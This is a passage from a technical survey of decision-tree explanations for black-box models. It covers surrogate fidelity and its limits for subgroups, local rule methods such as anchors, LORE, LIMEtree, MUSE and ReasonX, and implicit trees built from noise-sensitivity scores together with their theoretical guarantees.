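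According to the survey, several studies found that optimal trees were a few percentage points more accurate on new data than greedy ones. The survey also describes SPLIT, a 2025 method that optimises the upper levels of the tree and grows the rest greedily, which is much faster than optimising the whole tree and nearly as good. Shikuri and Fujisawa (2025), in *Surrogate Graph Partitioning for Spatial Prediction*, argue that such solvers have made trees more useful as surrogates. But an optimal tree is optimal only for the sample the solver received, so its fidelity still needs measuring on fresh queries.

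An investigator using a solver has to specify how much added fidelity would justify an extra test, but often can't do so in advance. In *Synthesizing Pareto-Optimal Interpretations for Black-Box Models*, Torfah, Shah and colleagues (2021) therefore compute every explanation for which no other is at least as good on both fidelity and simplicity and better on one of them. Their method produces decision diagrams, in which branches can rejoin. Each time it finds such an explanation, it rules out everything that is worse on both counts and searches separately for simpler explanations and for more faithful ones.

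Their main example is a module that decides whether an aircraft's camera is reliable while the aircraft taxis along a runway. The diagrams below differ in fidelity, measured on sampled inputs, and in simplicity, scored from 0 to 1. Diagrams score higher for simplicity if they are small and use the features the user prefers.

| What the diagram tests | Fidelity | Simplicity |
|---|---|---|
| Time of day | 61% | 0.95 |
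| Starting position, then sometimes time of day | 90% | 0.89 |
| Clouds, time of day and starting position | 94% | 0.71 |

The middle diagram reduces to one rule, which is to trust the camera if the aircraft starts within 0.5 metres of the centreline, or within 2.5 metres between 8 a.m. and noon. The most faithful diagram needs three more tests to gain another four points of fidelity. Someone who asked only for that diagram would not see how little fidelity the simpler one loses.

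Each run found between three and seven compromises. Most took seconds to compute, but the slowest took more than 20 minutes, for a model with only four features to test. The runs in one set used 333 to 365 samples each. If some diagram in the permitted class matches the model exactly, that is enough to guarantee, with 95% confidence, an error within five percentage points of the best possible. The model that a surrogate approximates usually has no exact match in the class, and the formula that Torfah and colleagues give for that case requires about 14,000 samples instead of 333.

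*Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers* (Ozaki, Confalonieri and colleagues, 2024) measured how the size of a tree fitted to a language model affects its errors. The models were two versions each of BERT (2018) and RoBERTa (2019), which fill in missing words. Each sentence described someone's birth period, birthplace and occupation, and the model had to choose "he" or "she". For every model, trees with three tests were wrong on fewer than 20% of the sampled sentences. Ten tests were enough to keep the errors to five or fewer in a sample of 336, and 18 tests removed them. Occupation mattered most, and the most common rule in the trees was that a nurse is "she".

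These errors come from the same samples used to grow the trees. To estimate fidelity from them, Ozaki and colleagues proved a formula for the number of samples needed, which depends on how many trees are possible and how many errors the investigator will accept. With their settings, it guarantees at least 80% fidelity with 90% confidence. The guarantee was unnecessary in this experiment because the template can produce only 360 different sentences, and querying the model on all of them would have given the exact fidelity. The trees also describe only one narrow choice within the language model, and the study gives no evidence that a small tree could describe the rest of the model.

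Parts of a network can be simpler than the whole. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (2024) studied a network that judges whether a logical formula can be satisfied, and fitted trees to predict when individual neurons were strongly active. Trees with four leaves predicted this reliably, and larger trees were not significantly better. This result doesn't show how large a tree would need to be for neurons in a large language model.

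Results from 2026 suggest that the trade-off between a tree's size and its fidelity gets worse as models get more complex. State and colleagues report that surrogates for a whole model have to grow to gain fidelity, while those for the neighbourhood of one instance stay small. Even for these local surrogates, *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) reports that the fidelity of ordinary trees levelled off or fell once the network had more than two or three layers.

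### The dispute over surrogates

Rudin objects that an explanation that is sometimes wrong can mislead people without warning. This objection applies to every tree in this section. Rudin proposes training a readable model and using that instead, and the survey quotes a remark by Rudin and colleagues that "understandable models have understandable flaws". The survey also gives a reason to expect this to work: for many real tasks, several quite different models reach almost the same accuracy, so a readable one may be among them.

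Defenders of surrogates reply that readable models often predict less well. In Bastani and colleagues' diabetes data, the forest reached an AUROC of 0.84 in predicting actual diagnoses, compared with 0.80 for a rule list, 0.79 for a simple linear model and 0.70 for a decision tree. The gap between the forest and the rule list is weak evidence because the test set contained only about 20 patients with diabetes, so a difference of 0.04 could easily be chance. The survey supports the defenders on trees in particular, stating that a single tree can rarely compete on complex prediction tasks.

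Craven and Shavlik's results suggest using the surrogate tree in place of the network, a compromise that neither side emphasises. On the heart disease data, the tree that imitated the network was almost 11 points more accurate than the tree trained directly on patient data, and less than 3 points behind the network. If a hospital had used that tree instead of the network, there would have been no gap between the explanation and the model. This doesn't always work, since Eshbaugh's surrogates lost their network's advantage, but anyone with the true outcomes can easily check by measuring the surrogate's accuracy along with its fidelity.

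The defenders' better argument is that an imperfect tree can still reveal real faults in the model. The physicians didn't have to trust the diabetes tree, because the researchers looked for the same effect in the forest and in the patient records and found it in both. The researchers also checked the answers to four of their user-study questions against the forest. All four of the tree's answers were right, compared with three of the rule list's. People can use a surrogate in this way to find possible faults, then query the model to determine whether they are real. A surrogate is also often the only option for an outside auditor, who can't make a company replace its model with a readable one.

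High overall fidelity doesn't support Bastani and colleagues' conclusion that an expert who approves the tree can use the model with some confidence. They argue that if the tree is a good approximation, any significant bias in the model should appear in the tree.

Suppose a lender's model approves anyone who earns more than 30,000, except recent immigrants, whom it always refuses. Of 1,000 applicants, 50 are recent immigrants, and all 50 earn more than 30,000. A surrogate with the single test "income above 30,000" matches the model on the other 950, so its fidelity is 95% overall but zero for the immigrants. An expert who reads the tree sees a sensible rule with no test for immigration status and wrongly concludes that the lender treats immigrants like everyone else.

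In general, if the overall fidelity is F, the fidelity for a group that makes up a share p of the inputs can be as low as

1 − (1 − F)/p,

or zero if this is negative.

| Group's share of inputs | Lowest possible fidelity for the group when F = 95% |
|---|---|
| 5% or less | 0% |
| 10% | 50% |
| 20% | 75% |
| 50% | 90% |

One more test would make the lender's surrogate exact, and TREPAN would search for it next. In a more complicated model, larger sources of error can use up the limited number of tests and leave the errors on a small group uncorrected. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (Yao, Jia and colleagues, 2026) describes the same danger for any single model fitted to a mixed population, where the largest group dominates the fit and good overall results hide the failure on a minority.

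If the investigator knows which groups matter, they can measure fidelity separately for each, which doesn't take many queries. If the tree and the model agree on all 59 randomly chosen members of a group, the investigator can be 95% confident that fidelity for that group is at least 95%. To find groups that nobody has thought of, the investigator can label fresh samples "agree" or "disagree" and grow a second tree to predict the label. In the lender's case, the second tree would first test whether the applicant is a recent immigrant.

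## Explaining one prediction with a local rule or local tree

Even if a tree would need a million leaves to represent a whole model, a simple rule may describe the model's behaviour near one input, such as one applicant's data. A local explanation describes the model only near that input, using either a single rule or a small tree fitted to similar inputs.

### Lazy decision trees

An ordinary tree-building program chooses each test for its average benefit across all branches, although each instance follows only one. *Lazy Decision Trees* (Friedman, Kohavi and Yun, 1996) describes a program that waits until it receives an instance to classify. It then chooses the test that is most informative in the branch that instance will take, keeps only the training records in that branch, and repeats, so it builds only the path the instance follows.

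Suppose 20 of 1,000 patients carry a rare antibody and all 20 are ill, while half of the other 980 are ill. Testing for the antibody lowers the average Gini impurity only from 0.50 to 0.49, so an ordinary program would probably test something else first. For a carrier, the same test lowers the impurity from 0.50 to zero, so the lazy program can stop after one test.

A lazy tree learns from past records with known outcomes and makes its own prediction without querying a black box, so it doesn't explain an existing model. An investigator could replace the recorded outcomes with a model's outputs, but the path would still depend on a fixed set of records, few of which remain after several tests.

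### Anchors

An anchor is a rule that nearly fixes the model's output, whatever the rest of the input contains. In one example, a model that judges film reviews almost always gives a positive verdict when the words "not" and "bad" both appear. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, define the precision of a rule A for an instance x as

precision(A) = Pr[f(z) = f(x) | z satisfies A],

where z is a randomly altered version of x. An anchor with 95% precision is a 0.05-error certificate, except that a condition can cover a range of values, such as an age between 28 and 37. The basic search has four steps.

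1. Start with the empty rule, which applies to every input.
2. Make a list of candidates by adding one further condition that the instance meets.
3. Estimate each candidate's precision by sampling inputs that satisfy it, querying the model, and counting how often the output stays the same.
4. Keep the candidate with the highest precision. Stop if it reaches the target, and otherwise return to step 2.

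For applicant 110 in the loan model, the empty rule has a precision of 50% if all eight instances are equally likely. Adding "passes check 1" or "passes check 2" raises it to 75%, while adding "fails check 3" lowers it to 25%. If the search chooses "passes check 1" first, adding "passes check 2" raises the precision to 100%.

Step 3 uses most of the queries. To reduce the number, the program focuses on two candidates at a time, the one with the best estimate so far and the alternative that could still turn out to be better. It stops when the alternative can't be better by more than a chosen tolerance, which was 0.1 in the published experiments. The full version keeps ten rules at each stage instead of one. Of the rules that reach the target, it returns the one with the widest coverage, meaning the one that applies to the largest share of inputs. Each explanation took between a few seconds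 and a few minutes.

The rule reaches the target precision with a stated probability, 95% in these experiments, but this guarantee holds only for the distribution of altered inputs. For tabular data, the program creates these inputs by keeping the features in the rule and copying the rest from a real record. For photographs, it pastes another picture over everything outside the rule, and a model may behave differently on such artificial inputs. The guarantee also doesn't cover the rule's length, and Blanc and colleagues later proved that the search can return needlessly long rules.

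Anchors can expose odd behaviour quickly. When a system was asked which animal was in a photograph of a dog, it answered "dog". The anchor for that answer was the single word "What" in the question, and the system also answered "dog" to a question about the floor.

Ribeiro and colleagues compared anchors with LIME, their earlier method, in a study of 26 students who had taken or were taking a machine learning course. LIME also queries the model on altered versions of an instance, but it fits a weighted sum to the outputs, giving more weight to the versions closest to the original. The students saw ten of a model's predictions, then one explanation, then another, and after each stage they predicted the model's output for ten new people. They were told to answer only when very confident.

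| Explanations seen | Income model: answered | Income model: correct | Rearrest model: answered | Rearrest model: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.6% | 54.8% | 63.5% | 83.1% |
| One LIME | 89.2% | 68.3% | 55.4% | 98.1% |
| One anchor | 43.1% | 100.0% | 24.6% | 97.8% |
| Two LIME | 78.5% | 89.9% | 63.1% | 72.9% |
| Two anchors | 62.3% | 87.4% | 45.4% | 95.8% |

The "correct" columns count only the questions students chose to answer. With one anchor for the income model, they answered fewer than half but made no mistakes, and they took 13 seconds per prediction, compared with 28.5 with LIME. It is obvious when an anchor doesn't apply, whereas a weighted sum like LIME's gives a result for anyone.

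The advantage is less clear after two explanations. For the income model, multiplying the two columns gives about 71% right and 8% wrong answers with LIME, against 54% right and 8% wrong with anchors. For the rearrest model, the shares of right answers were nearly equal (46% and 43%), but LIME led to 17% wrong answers and anchors to 2%. Anchors therefore suit a reader who especially needs to avoid confident mistakes, and are less useful to someone who needs a prediction for every person.

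Anchors work badly near the boundary between two outputs, where almost any change to the instance alters the result. In one such case, the income model gave a man a 57% chance of earning over $50,000, and his anchor listed nine of his twelve features. A reader can infer from a rule this long that the case was close, but the rule applies to hardly anyone else. The Alan Turing Institute adds that the method must first divide continuous features into ranges, which can create arbitrary thresholds.

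### Local surrogate trees

A small tree can show both what supports an output and what would change it. *Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems* (Guidotti, Pedreschi and colleagues, 2018) introduced LORE, which fits a tree to a neighbourhood that it generates around the instance.

It produces the neighbourhood with a genetic algorithm, a search that repeatedly alters candidates and keeps the best. It starts with two groups of 500 copies of the instance. In each of ten rounds, it swaps some feature values between candidates and replaces others at random. It favours candidates that resemble the instance in both groups, but one group favours those with the same output as the instance and the other those with a different output. The final 1,000 inputs therefore lie on both sides of the model's boundary. If every candidate needs a query in every round, one explanation takes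 about 10,000 queries.

LORE then grows an ordinary decision tree on these inputs. The path the instance follows through the tree becomes a rule, and the paths to the opposite output become counterfactual rules. LORE keeps only the counterfactual rules that require the fewest changes to the instance.

In one of the paper's examples, a lender refuses a loan to a 22-year-old clerk with an income of 800. The rule for the refusal is "age at most 25, job is clerk, and income at most 900". Four paths in the tree lead to approval. Two of them require a single change, either an income above 900 or a different job. LORE reports these two and drops the others, which require the applicant to be over 25 and to meet another condition.

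Guidotti and colleagues tested LORE on three datasets about income, credit and rearrest. The black boxes were random forests, neural networks and support vector machines. The local tree gave the same output as the black box for the instance being explained 96% of the time. In the other 4%, the outputs differed, so the tree's path can't be a reason for the black box's decision.

The counterfactuals were much less reliable. When the researchers made the suggested changes and queried the model, its prediction matched the tree's in only 59% of cases. An applicant who followed the advice would often be refused again. Checking a suggestion takes only one query, so anyone using a surrogate tree should check each counterfactual before passing it on.

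The paper also compares the local trees with one global tree. On the credit data, fidelity was 0.988 for the local trees and 0.571 for the global tree, but these figures were measured on the inputs used to fit each tree, and the local neighbourhoods are easier to imitate. Agreement with the black box on the instances to be explained is a fairer comparison, and there the gap was small, with 92.5% for the local trees and 88.0% for the global tree. The local trees were also somewhat shallower, with an average depth of about 5 instead of 6 on the credit data and 4.7 instead of 12 on the rearrest data.

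Sokol and Flach (2020), in *LIMEtree*, have a different reason for replacing LIME's weighted sum with a tree. A sum misrepresents the effects of features when those effects aren't additive. In their example, a photograph of an Eskimo dog is divided into 11 segments, and LIME gave the two most important segments weights of 0.4 and 0.3. With only the most important one visible, the model's probability for "Eskimo dog" was 77%, and uncovering the other raised it by just four percentage points. A tree can test the second segment only where it makes a difference.

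LIMEtree also predicts the probabilities of several classes in each leaf, while LIME needs a separate formula for each class. A user can get a rule, a counterfactual, or the answer to a what-if question from a single tree, and these can't contradict one another. Sokol and Flach state that the tree can match the model perfectly under certain conditions. The photograph has 11 segments, each either visible or hidden, which gives 2^11 = 2,048 versions, so a tree with at most 2,048 leaves can always match the model on all of them. The match isn't guaranteed for other photographs, and the results depend on how the program hides a segment. When it filled the hidden segments with black instead of their average colour, the model's top two predictions became Siberian husky and chihuahua.

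A small tree may fit a black-box model poorly even near a single instance. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* measures local fidelity as R², which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for a surrogate no better than a constant guess. Ordinary local trees lose fidelity on deeper networks, and weighted sums lose more, often scoring below 0.2 on networks with three or more layers. The main experiments used a network with four hidden layers. These are the results for four of the eight datasets.

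| Dataset | Weighted sum | Ordinary tree | Neural decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| California house prices | 0.30 | 0.89 | 0.96 |
| Diabetes progression | 0.89 | 0.56 | 0.92 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.24 | 0.44 | 0.58 |
| Ames house prices | 0.87 | 0.51 | 0.71 |

A neural decision tree starts as an ordinary tree fitted to the neighbourhood. The program then replaces each yes-or-no test with a smooth function, tanh(γ(x − α)), where α is the threshold and γ controls how sharply the answer changes, so that it can adjust all the thresholds and leaf values together. The adjusted tree had higher fidelity than the ordinary tree on all eight datasets, although a weighted sum was still better for the Ames house prices.

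The improvement makes the tree harder to read. The paper maintains that a reader can still trace a path from root to leaf, but with γ set to 1, as in the experiments, the output mixes the values of several leaves, so no single path determines it. For a feature that runs from 0 to 1, the smooth test then starts out with values between −0.76 and 0.76, and never gets close to a definite yes (1) or no (−1). Turning the smooth tests back into thresholds to extract a rule produces a different tree, whose fidelity needs to be measured separately.

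### Letting the user choose what to explore

A doctor may want to know what a model predicts for a group, such as smokers who don't exercise, rather than for one patient. *Faithful and Customizable Explanations of Black Box Models* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2019) presents MUSE, a method for answering such questions. The user names the features of interest, here smoking and exercise. MUSE then produces rules on two levels. The outer conditions use only those features to define groups, and the inner rules describe the model's output within each group.

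The program chooses rules from a large pool of candidates. Its score rises with agreement with the model and coverage, and falls with rule length and overlap between rules. The experiments allowed at most 20 rules and five groups. Finding the best set is NP-hard, but the search is guaranteed to reach at least about one fifth of the best possible score. Because the score combines several measures, this doesn't guarantee any particular fidelity.

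In one study, 33 people each answered five questions about a network that diagnosed depression, using one of three kinds of explanation. Those given MUSE rules got 94.5% right and took 160 seconds per question. Those given a flat set of rules got 89.2% right and took 231 seconds, and those given an ordered rule list got 83.7% right and took 369 seconds. Another eleven people, given MUSE rules organised around the features in each question, got 98.3% right and took 78 seconds. With 55 answers in that group, the gain in accuracy amounts to about two answers, so the time saved is the more convincing result. Lakkaraju and colleagues marked the answers against the explanation, not the network, so the study shows that people could read the rules, but not that they learned how the network behaves.

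ReasonX, a tool by State and colleagues, lets the user set conditions that the explanation must meet. It turns every path of a tree into a list of inequalities, adds the user's conditions, discards the combinations that no instance can satisfy, and reports the rest. The tree can be the model itself or a surrogate for it.

In one demonstration, a tree predicts that a 61-year-old man earns at most $50,000. The user looks for changes that would reverse the prediction without altering race, sex or type of employer, or lowering age or education. ReasonX finds that the man's capital gains would have to be between 5,095.5 and 5,316.5, or above 7,055.5. A gain of 5,200 would be enough but a gain of 6,000 would not, an oddity that a single counterfactual would not reveal. The researchers then added a second tree, trained on the other half of the data, and searched for changes that worked in both.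 The lower limit rose to 5,119, so a gain of 5,100 would reverse the first tree's prediction but not the second's.

State and colleagues also compared ReasonX with anchors on 100 people from the income data, using a surrogate of depth 3 that agreed with the black box on 92% of new cases. Both methods had to meet a confidence threshold of 95%.

| | Anchors | ReasonX |
|---|---|---|
| People who received a rule | 100% | 70% |
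| Average precision | 93.0% | 97.9% |
| Average coverage | 17% | 69% |
| Time per rule | 0.30 s | 0.01 s |

ReasonX looks better on precision, coverage and speed, but its averages leave out the 30% of people for whom it found no rule, who are probably the harder cases. The times also exclude preparation, such as building the surrogate. When ReasonX used local surrogates on German credit data, the local trees had a fidelity of 95%, but it found a counterfactual rule for only 65% of applicants. The researchers attribute such failures to neighbourhoods too narrow to include any input with the opposite output. LORE avoids this problem by generating half of its inputs with the opposite output. Nobody has yet tested ReasonX with users.

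### What each method requires

| Method | Main cost | Guarantee | What the user chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchors | New queries for every explanation | Target precision on altered inputs, with a stated probability | Target, ranges for numbers, way of altering inputs |
| LORE | About 10,000 queries and a new tree for every explanation | None | Size of the neighbourhood, measure of similarity |
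| LIMEtree | New queries and a new tree for every explanation | Perfect match on altered inputs, under certain conditions | Segments, way of hiding them, classes to compare |
| LIME with neural trees | As for LIMEtree, plus adjusting the tree | Small changes to the input change the explanation only slightly, for a fixed tree | Width of the neighbourhood, sharpness of the tests |
| MUSE | One query per record and a long search | A score within a fixed factor of the best | Features of interest, limits on the rules |
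| ReasonX | One surrogate for many explanations | Answers are correct for the surrogate | Surrogate, conditions, minimum confidence |

An outside auditor with a limited number of queries may have to use a surrogate of the whole model instead of local explanations. Explaining 1,000 decisions with LORE could take ten million queries, while a surrogate of the whole model takes perhaps 15,000 and can then be used to explain any decision, though less faithfully in places.

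### Why separate explanations may not fit together

In the loan model, the anchors for applicants 110, 101 and 011 are "passes checks 1 and 2", "passes checks 1 and 3" and "passes checks 2 and 3". Each rule is correct for every applicant it covers. But no decision tree has all three as paths, because every path includes the test at the root and no check appears in all three rules. The rules from a lazy decision tree may not fit in one tree either, since a carrier of the rare antibody and a non-carrier can start with different tests.

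Approximate rules can also contradict each other. With a target of 75%, applicant 110 could get the rule "passes check 1, so approve", and applicant 100 could get "fails check 2, so decline". Each rule is right for three of the four instances it covers. Applicant 101 passes check 1 and fails check 2, so both rules apply and give opposite answers.

Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that anchors can conflict but consider it unlikely at high precision. A short calculation supports them for a single pair of rules. Wherever two rules with different outputs overlap, at least one is wrong. If each has a precision of at least τ under the same distribution, then

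Pr[both apply] ≤ (1 − τ) · (Pr[A applies] + Pr[B applies]).

For two rules that each cover 20% of inputs, with τ = 0.95, the overlap is at most 2% of inputs. But conflicts can accumulate as the number of rules grows. The limit doesn't hold if the program alters the inputs differently for each instance, as it does with text and images.

Repeated runs of the same method can explain the same instance differently. Guidotti and colleagues ran LORE and anchors ten times on each case and measured how much the sets of features in the rules overlapped, where 1 means identical sets. For a neural network on the credit data, the overlap was 0.69 for LORE and 0.53 for anchors. For a support vector machine, it was 0.82 for LORE and 0.32 for anchors. Explanations can also differ between neighbouring instances. In the neural-tree experiments, ordinary local trees for a handwritten digit and its two nearest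 neighbours ranked the features quite differently, with an average similarity of 0.51, where 1 means the same relative importance.

This makes local explanations a poor basis for reconstructing a lender's overall policy. Ribeiro and colleagues select anchors that together cover as many cases as possible, but ten of them left about half of the cases in the rearrest data without a rule. LIME is worse in this respect, as Lakkaraju and colleagues point out, because it doesn't specify where each local formula applies. MUSE does specify this, and only 1% to 2% of its rules' coverage overlapped. ReasonX's rules don't overlap when they all come from one tree, but then that tree's errors carry over into every explanation.

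Paths computed separately form a single tree if a fixed rule determines each test and uses nothing about the instance except its answers to earlier tests. Every applicant then starts with the same test, and two applicants stay on the same path until a test gives them different answers.

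## Following one path through a tree that is never built

If a fixed rule chooses each test using only the answers to earlier tests, a program can compute any instance's path without computing the rest of the tree. In *Provably efficient, succinct, and precise explanations*, Blanc and colleagues used this idea to explain arbitrary black-box models. The rule determines every node of their implicit decision tree in advance, but the program computes a node only when someone requests it.

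### Three operations and a loop

The program identifies a node by the feature values on the path to it, such as "passed check 1, failed check 2". For any node, it must be able to do three things:

- determine whether the node is a leaf;
- return the feature that the node tests, if it isn't a leaf;
- return the output that the node holds, if it is a leaf.

The paper gives the operation that returns a feature the name "Query", which is easy to confuse with a query to the model. To explain an instance x, the program follows this loop:

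1. Start at the root with an empty set C.
2. If the current node is a leaf, go to step 4.
3. Find the feature that the node tests and add it to C. Move to the branch that matches x's value, and return to step 2.
4. Draw random instances that share x's values on C, query the model on them, and count how often the output differs from f(x). If the share is at most ε, return C as an ε-error certificate. Otherwise, return nothing.

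Suppose the rule tests the checks in order for applicant 101 in the loan model. The root tests check 1, which the applicant passes. The next node tests check 2, which the applicant fails, and the one after that tests check 3. The program then reaches a leaf and returns all three checks, having computed three of the tree's five internal nodes. Any tree path may include unnecessary features, as this one does with check 2.

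Step 4 is needed because the implicit tree only approximates the model. A path can end in a leaf where the tree is often wrong, and the features on that path are then not a certificate for the model. The check catches most such cases, so a bad path usually produces no explanation instead of a false one. A thousand queries are enough to measure an error near 10% to within about two percentage points.

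Theoretical computer scientists call programs of this kind local computation algorithms. *Fast Local Computation Algorithms* (Rubinfeld, Tamir and colleagues, 2011) defined them as algorithms that return any requested part of a large output without computing the whole. All the answers must fit a single valid output, whatever parts the user requests. *Space-efficient Local Computation Algorithms* (2011) explains why this is difficult: a problem often has many valid outputs, and many greedy algorithms arrive at different ones depending on the order of the requests. An implicit tree avoids this dependence on order because each test depends only on the path above it, not on which nodes the user has already seen.

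### Choosing tests by noise

The method needs a rule for choosing tests that works without any knowledge of the model's structure. Blanc and colleagues base theirs on noise sensitivity, NS_p(f), the probability that the output changes when each feature is independently redrawn with probability p. Fixing a feature that matters tends to make the rest of the model steadier. The score of feature i measures by how much:

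score(i) = NS_p(f) − ½ · [NS_p(f with i = 0) + NS_p(f with i = 1)].

The root tests the feature with the highest score. Every later node does the same for its own subfunction.

The card-payment model from earlier shows how this works. Its output is the exclusive-or of two of its 100 features, the buyer's country and the card's country. Let p be 0.1. A redrawn feature keeps its old value half the time, so each feature changes with probability 0.05. The output changes when exactly one of the two countries changes, which has probability

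2 · 0.05 · 0.95 = 0.095.

Fixing the buyer's country lowers the noise sensitivity from 0.095 to 0.05, because only a change in the card's country then matters. Fixing an irrelevant feature leaves the noise sensitivity unchanged.

| Feature fixed | Noise sensitivity afterwards | Score | Precision of a one-feature anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer's country | 0.050 | 0.045 | 50% |
| Card's country | 0.050 | 0.045 | 50% |
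| Any of the other 98 | 0.095 | 0 | 50% |

Once the tree has tested one country, the other scores 0.05 and everything else still scores 0. Two tests therefore settle the output.

The anchors heuristic adds whichever condition raises precision most. As the last column shows, every single feature leaves the precision at 50%, so the choice depends on chance variation in the samples. Blanc and colleagues point out that the resulting rule may include all 98 irrelevant features. Keeping several candidate rules at each stage improves the heuristic's chances in this example, but they note that this version also fails on similar models.

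Influence also identifies the two countries, but noise scores work better when part of the model is too complicated for any small tree to represent. Suppose a model outputs the result of check 1 when a switch is off and the parity of 50 account codes when it is on. Flipping any one of these 52 features changes the output exactly half the time, so they all have equal influence. But at p = 0.1, check 1 scores 0.024, the switch 0.011 and each code 0.00014. The codes score low because redrawing a tenth of them makes their parity almost random, so fixing one code barely stabilizes the output. A tree that tests only check 1 has 75% fidelity, whereas testing the codes doesn't improve fidelity until a path has tested all 50.

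### Estimating every score at once

An investigator can't calculate these scores exactly and has to estimate them from queries. The 2021 method estimates each feature's score separately, so the cost grows with the number of features. In *Reconstructing Decision Trees*, Blanc and colleagues found a way to estimate all the scores from the same two queries:

1. Draw a random instance x, and make a noisy copy y by redrawing each feature with probability p.
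2. Query the model on both. If the outputs are equal, record 0 for every feature.
3. If the outputs differ, record 1 for each feature that changed between x and y, and 1 − 1/(1 − p/2) for each feature that stayed the same. For p = 0.1, that is about −0.053.

The average of a feature's records over many pairs converges to its score. In the payment model, the outputs differ in 9.5% of pairs. Exactly one of the countries has changed in each of these pairs, so each country has changed in half of them and its average is 0.095 · (0.5 − 0.5 · 0.053), or 0.045. An irrelevant feature has changed in only 5% of the pairs whose outputs differ, and its positive and negative records cancel out.

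With 1,000 pairs, or 2,000 queries, the standard error is about 0.007 for the two countries and 0.002 for the other features, which is small enough to separate scores of 0.045 from scores of 0. Adding features requires few extra queries, because the number of pairs needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of features. Scores that are closer together take more queries to tell apart, but choosing a feature whose score is almost the highest does little harm, and the guarantee allows for it.

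### From short certificates to a guarantee

Let C be the size of the smallest exact certificate, averaged over all instances. Blanc and colleagues prove that, for a random instance, the method returns an ε-error certificate with probability at least 1 − δ. The certificate's size is polynomial in C, 1/ε and 1/δ and doesn't depend on the number of features. The running time is polynomial in the same quantities and in the number of features.

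This is surprising at first, because finding the smallest ε-error certificate for a given instance is hard. Unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can even approximate its size to within a factor of d^(1−α), for any α above 0. The theorem avoids this obstacle because its guarantee is weaker. The algorithm may fail on a share δ of instances, and the limit on a certificate's size depends on the average for the model, so an instance with an unusually short certificate may still get a longer one. The proof has three steps.

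**Short certificates imply a shallow tree.** The earlier bound on the depth of an exact tree is the square of the largest certificate that any instance needs, so a single instance can make the bound large. In the model that approves only applicants who pass all 40 checks, the one approved instance needs 40 features and every other instance needs one. The average certificate size is barely above 1, but the bound is 1,600.

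Smyth's theorem, proved in 2002 after Tardos had conjectured it, gets around this by letting the tree make errors. Suppose certificates of at most k features determine the output on all but a share ε³/30 of instances. Then some tree with error at most ε has a depth on the order of k²/ε³. To apply this when only the average C is known, Blanc and colleagues use Markov's inequality: if the average is C, at most one instance in t can need more than t · C features. With t = 30/ε³, certificates of up to 30C/ε³ features cover enough instances, and the depth comes out on the order of

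C²/ε⁹.

Let D be the smallest depth at which some tree has error ε. The greedy noise-based tree reaches an error of the same order at a depth of about (D/ε)³. The proof is based on the average noise sensitivity of the subfunctions at the current leaves, which each new level of tests lowers by the scores of the features tested. While the greedy tree's error is still large, a typical leaf must have some feature with a substantial score, because if every feature mattered very little, no tree could predict the output well with at most D tests. The average starts below 1 and can't go below 0, so the large reductions must end within about (D/ε)³ levels.

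An earlier proof of a similar result, in *Universal guarantees for decision tree induction via a higher-order splitting criterion*, depended on an inequality that later turned out to be false. In *Reconstructing Decision Trees*, Blanc and colleagues give a proof that doesn't use that inequality.

**A tree that is accurate overall is accurate at the leaves most instances reach.** Suppose the greedy tree disagrees with the model on at most εδ/2 of all instances, which for ε = δ = 0.1 is a fidelity of at least 99.5%. The error at a random instance's leaf then averages at most 0.5%, so by Markov's inequality at most 5% of instances reach leaves with an error above 10%. The tree gives the wrong output for at most another 0.5%. For the remaining 94.5% or more, the tree matches the model on the instance itself and on at least 90% of the others at its leaf, so the path is a 0.1-error certificate.

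At ε = 0.1, the factor 1/ε⁹ in the depth bound is a billion, before multiplying by C² and the constants. The greedy step then cubes that bound, and the last step requires a tree error well below 0.1. With C = 2 and both ε and δ at 0.1, the formulas allow a depth above 10^50 even if every hidden constant is 1, whereas the payment model, which also has C = 2, needs only two tests. No path needs more tests than the model has features, so the theorem sets no useful limit on the length of an explanation for any real model.

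### How much of the bound comes from the proof

Stronger assumptions and newer mathematics reduce these figures considerably, so much of the excess comes from the proof rather than the method. If every instance has a certificate of at most C features, the results in *Reconstructing Decision Trees* give the greedy tree a depth on the order of C⁵/ε², where ε is the tree's error. For C = 2 and ε = 0.1, that is 3,200, ignoring constant factors.

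A result from November 2026 helps with average certificates. Turturean (2026), in *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture*, used an AI research system to settle a question about quantum computers, and one step of the proof concerns certificates. Blanc, Docter and colleagues (2026), in *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture*, an exposition of the result, call this step the certificate-influence inequality. If c(x) is the size of a certificate for x, then some feature changes the output when flipped with probability at least

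4 · E[1{f(x) = 1}/c(x)] · E[1{f(x) = 0}/c(x)],

where each average runs over all instances and counts only those with the stated output. For a model that approves half of all instances and has certificates of two features throughout, the bound is 1/4. Because the formula averages 1/c(x), a few instances with huge certificates hardly weaken it.

This inequality leads to a depth limit for a tree that always tests the most influential feature, without using Smyth's theorem:

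1. Every certificate must contain all of the instance's decisive features, the ones that change the output when flipped alone, so an instance has at most C of them on average.
2. Each level of tests lowers that average by the flip probabilities of the features tested.
3. At most a share ε/2 of instances can need certificates of more than 2C/ε features. Leaving those out and applying the inequality at each leaf shows that, while the tree's error is above ε, every level lowers the average by at least ε⁴/(4C²).
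4. The average can't go below 0, so the tree reaches error ε within 4C³/ε⁴ levels.

For C = 2 and ε = 0.1, the limit is 320,000 levels, with no hidden constant. The bound derived from Smyth's theorem is 4 billion levels for the best tree and about 10^31 for the greedy one, before constants are included. Even 320,000 is useless as a forecast for a model that needs two tests, but it is so much smaller than the original bound that we have a reason not to read the original as an estimate of what the method would do.

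### Keeping every answer on the same tree

*Reconstructing Decision Trees* starts from a different assumption. It supposes that some tree with s leaves nearly matches the model, disagreeing with it on a share opt of instances, and that the investigator doesn't have this tree. Its program then returns the output of one fixed tree T for any instance, with these bounds:

- **Error:** T disagrees with the model on at most a constant times opt, plus ε.
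- **Size:** T has at most s^O((log s)²/ε³) leaves.
- **Queries:** each instance takes on the order of (log s)⁹ · log d/ε⁹ queries, with a further factor for the program's confidence.

The query bound depends on log s, so the program needs far fewer queries than any method would need to learn a tree with s leaves in full, at least when s is very large. For small trees, the constants dominate. With s = 32 and ε = 0.1, the formula gives about 2 × 10^15 × log d queries.

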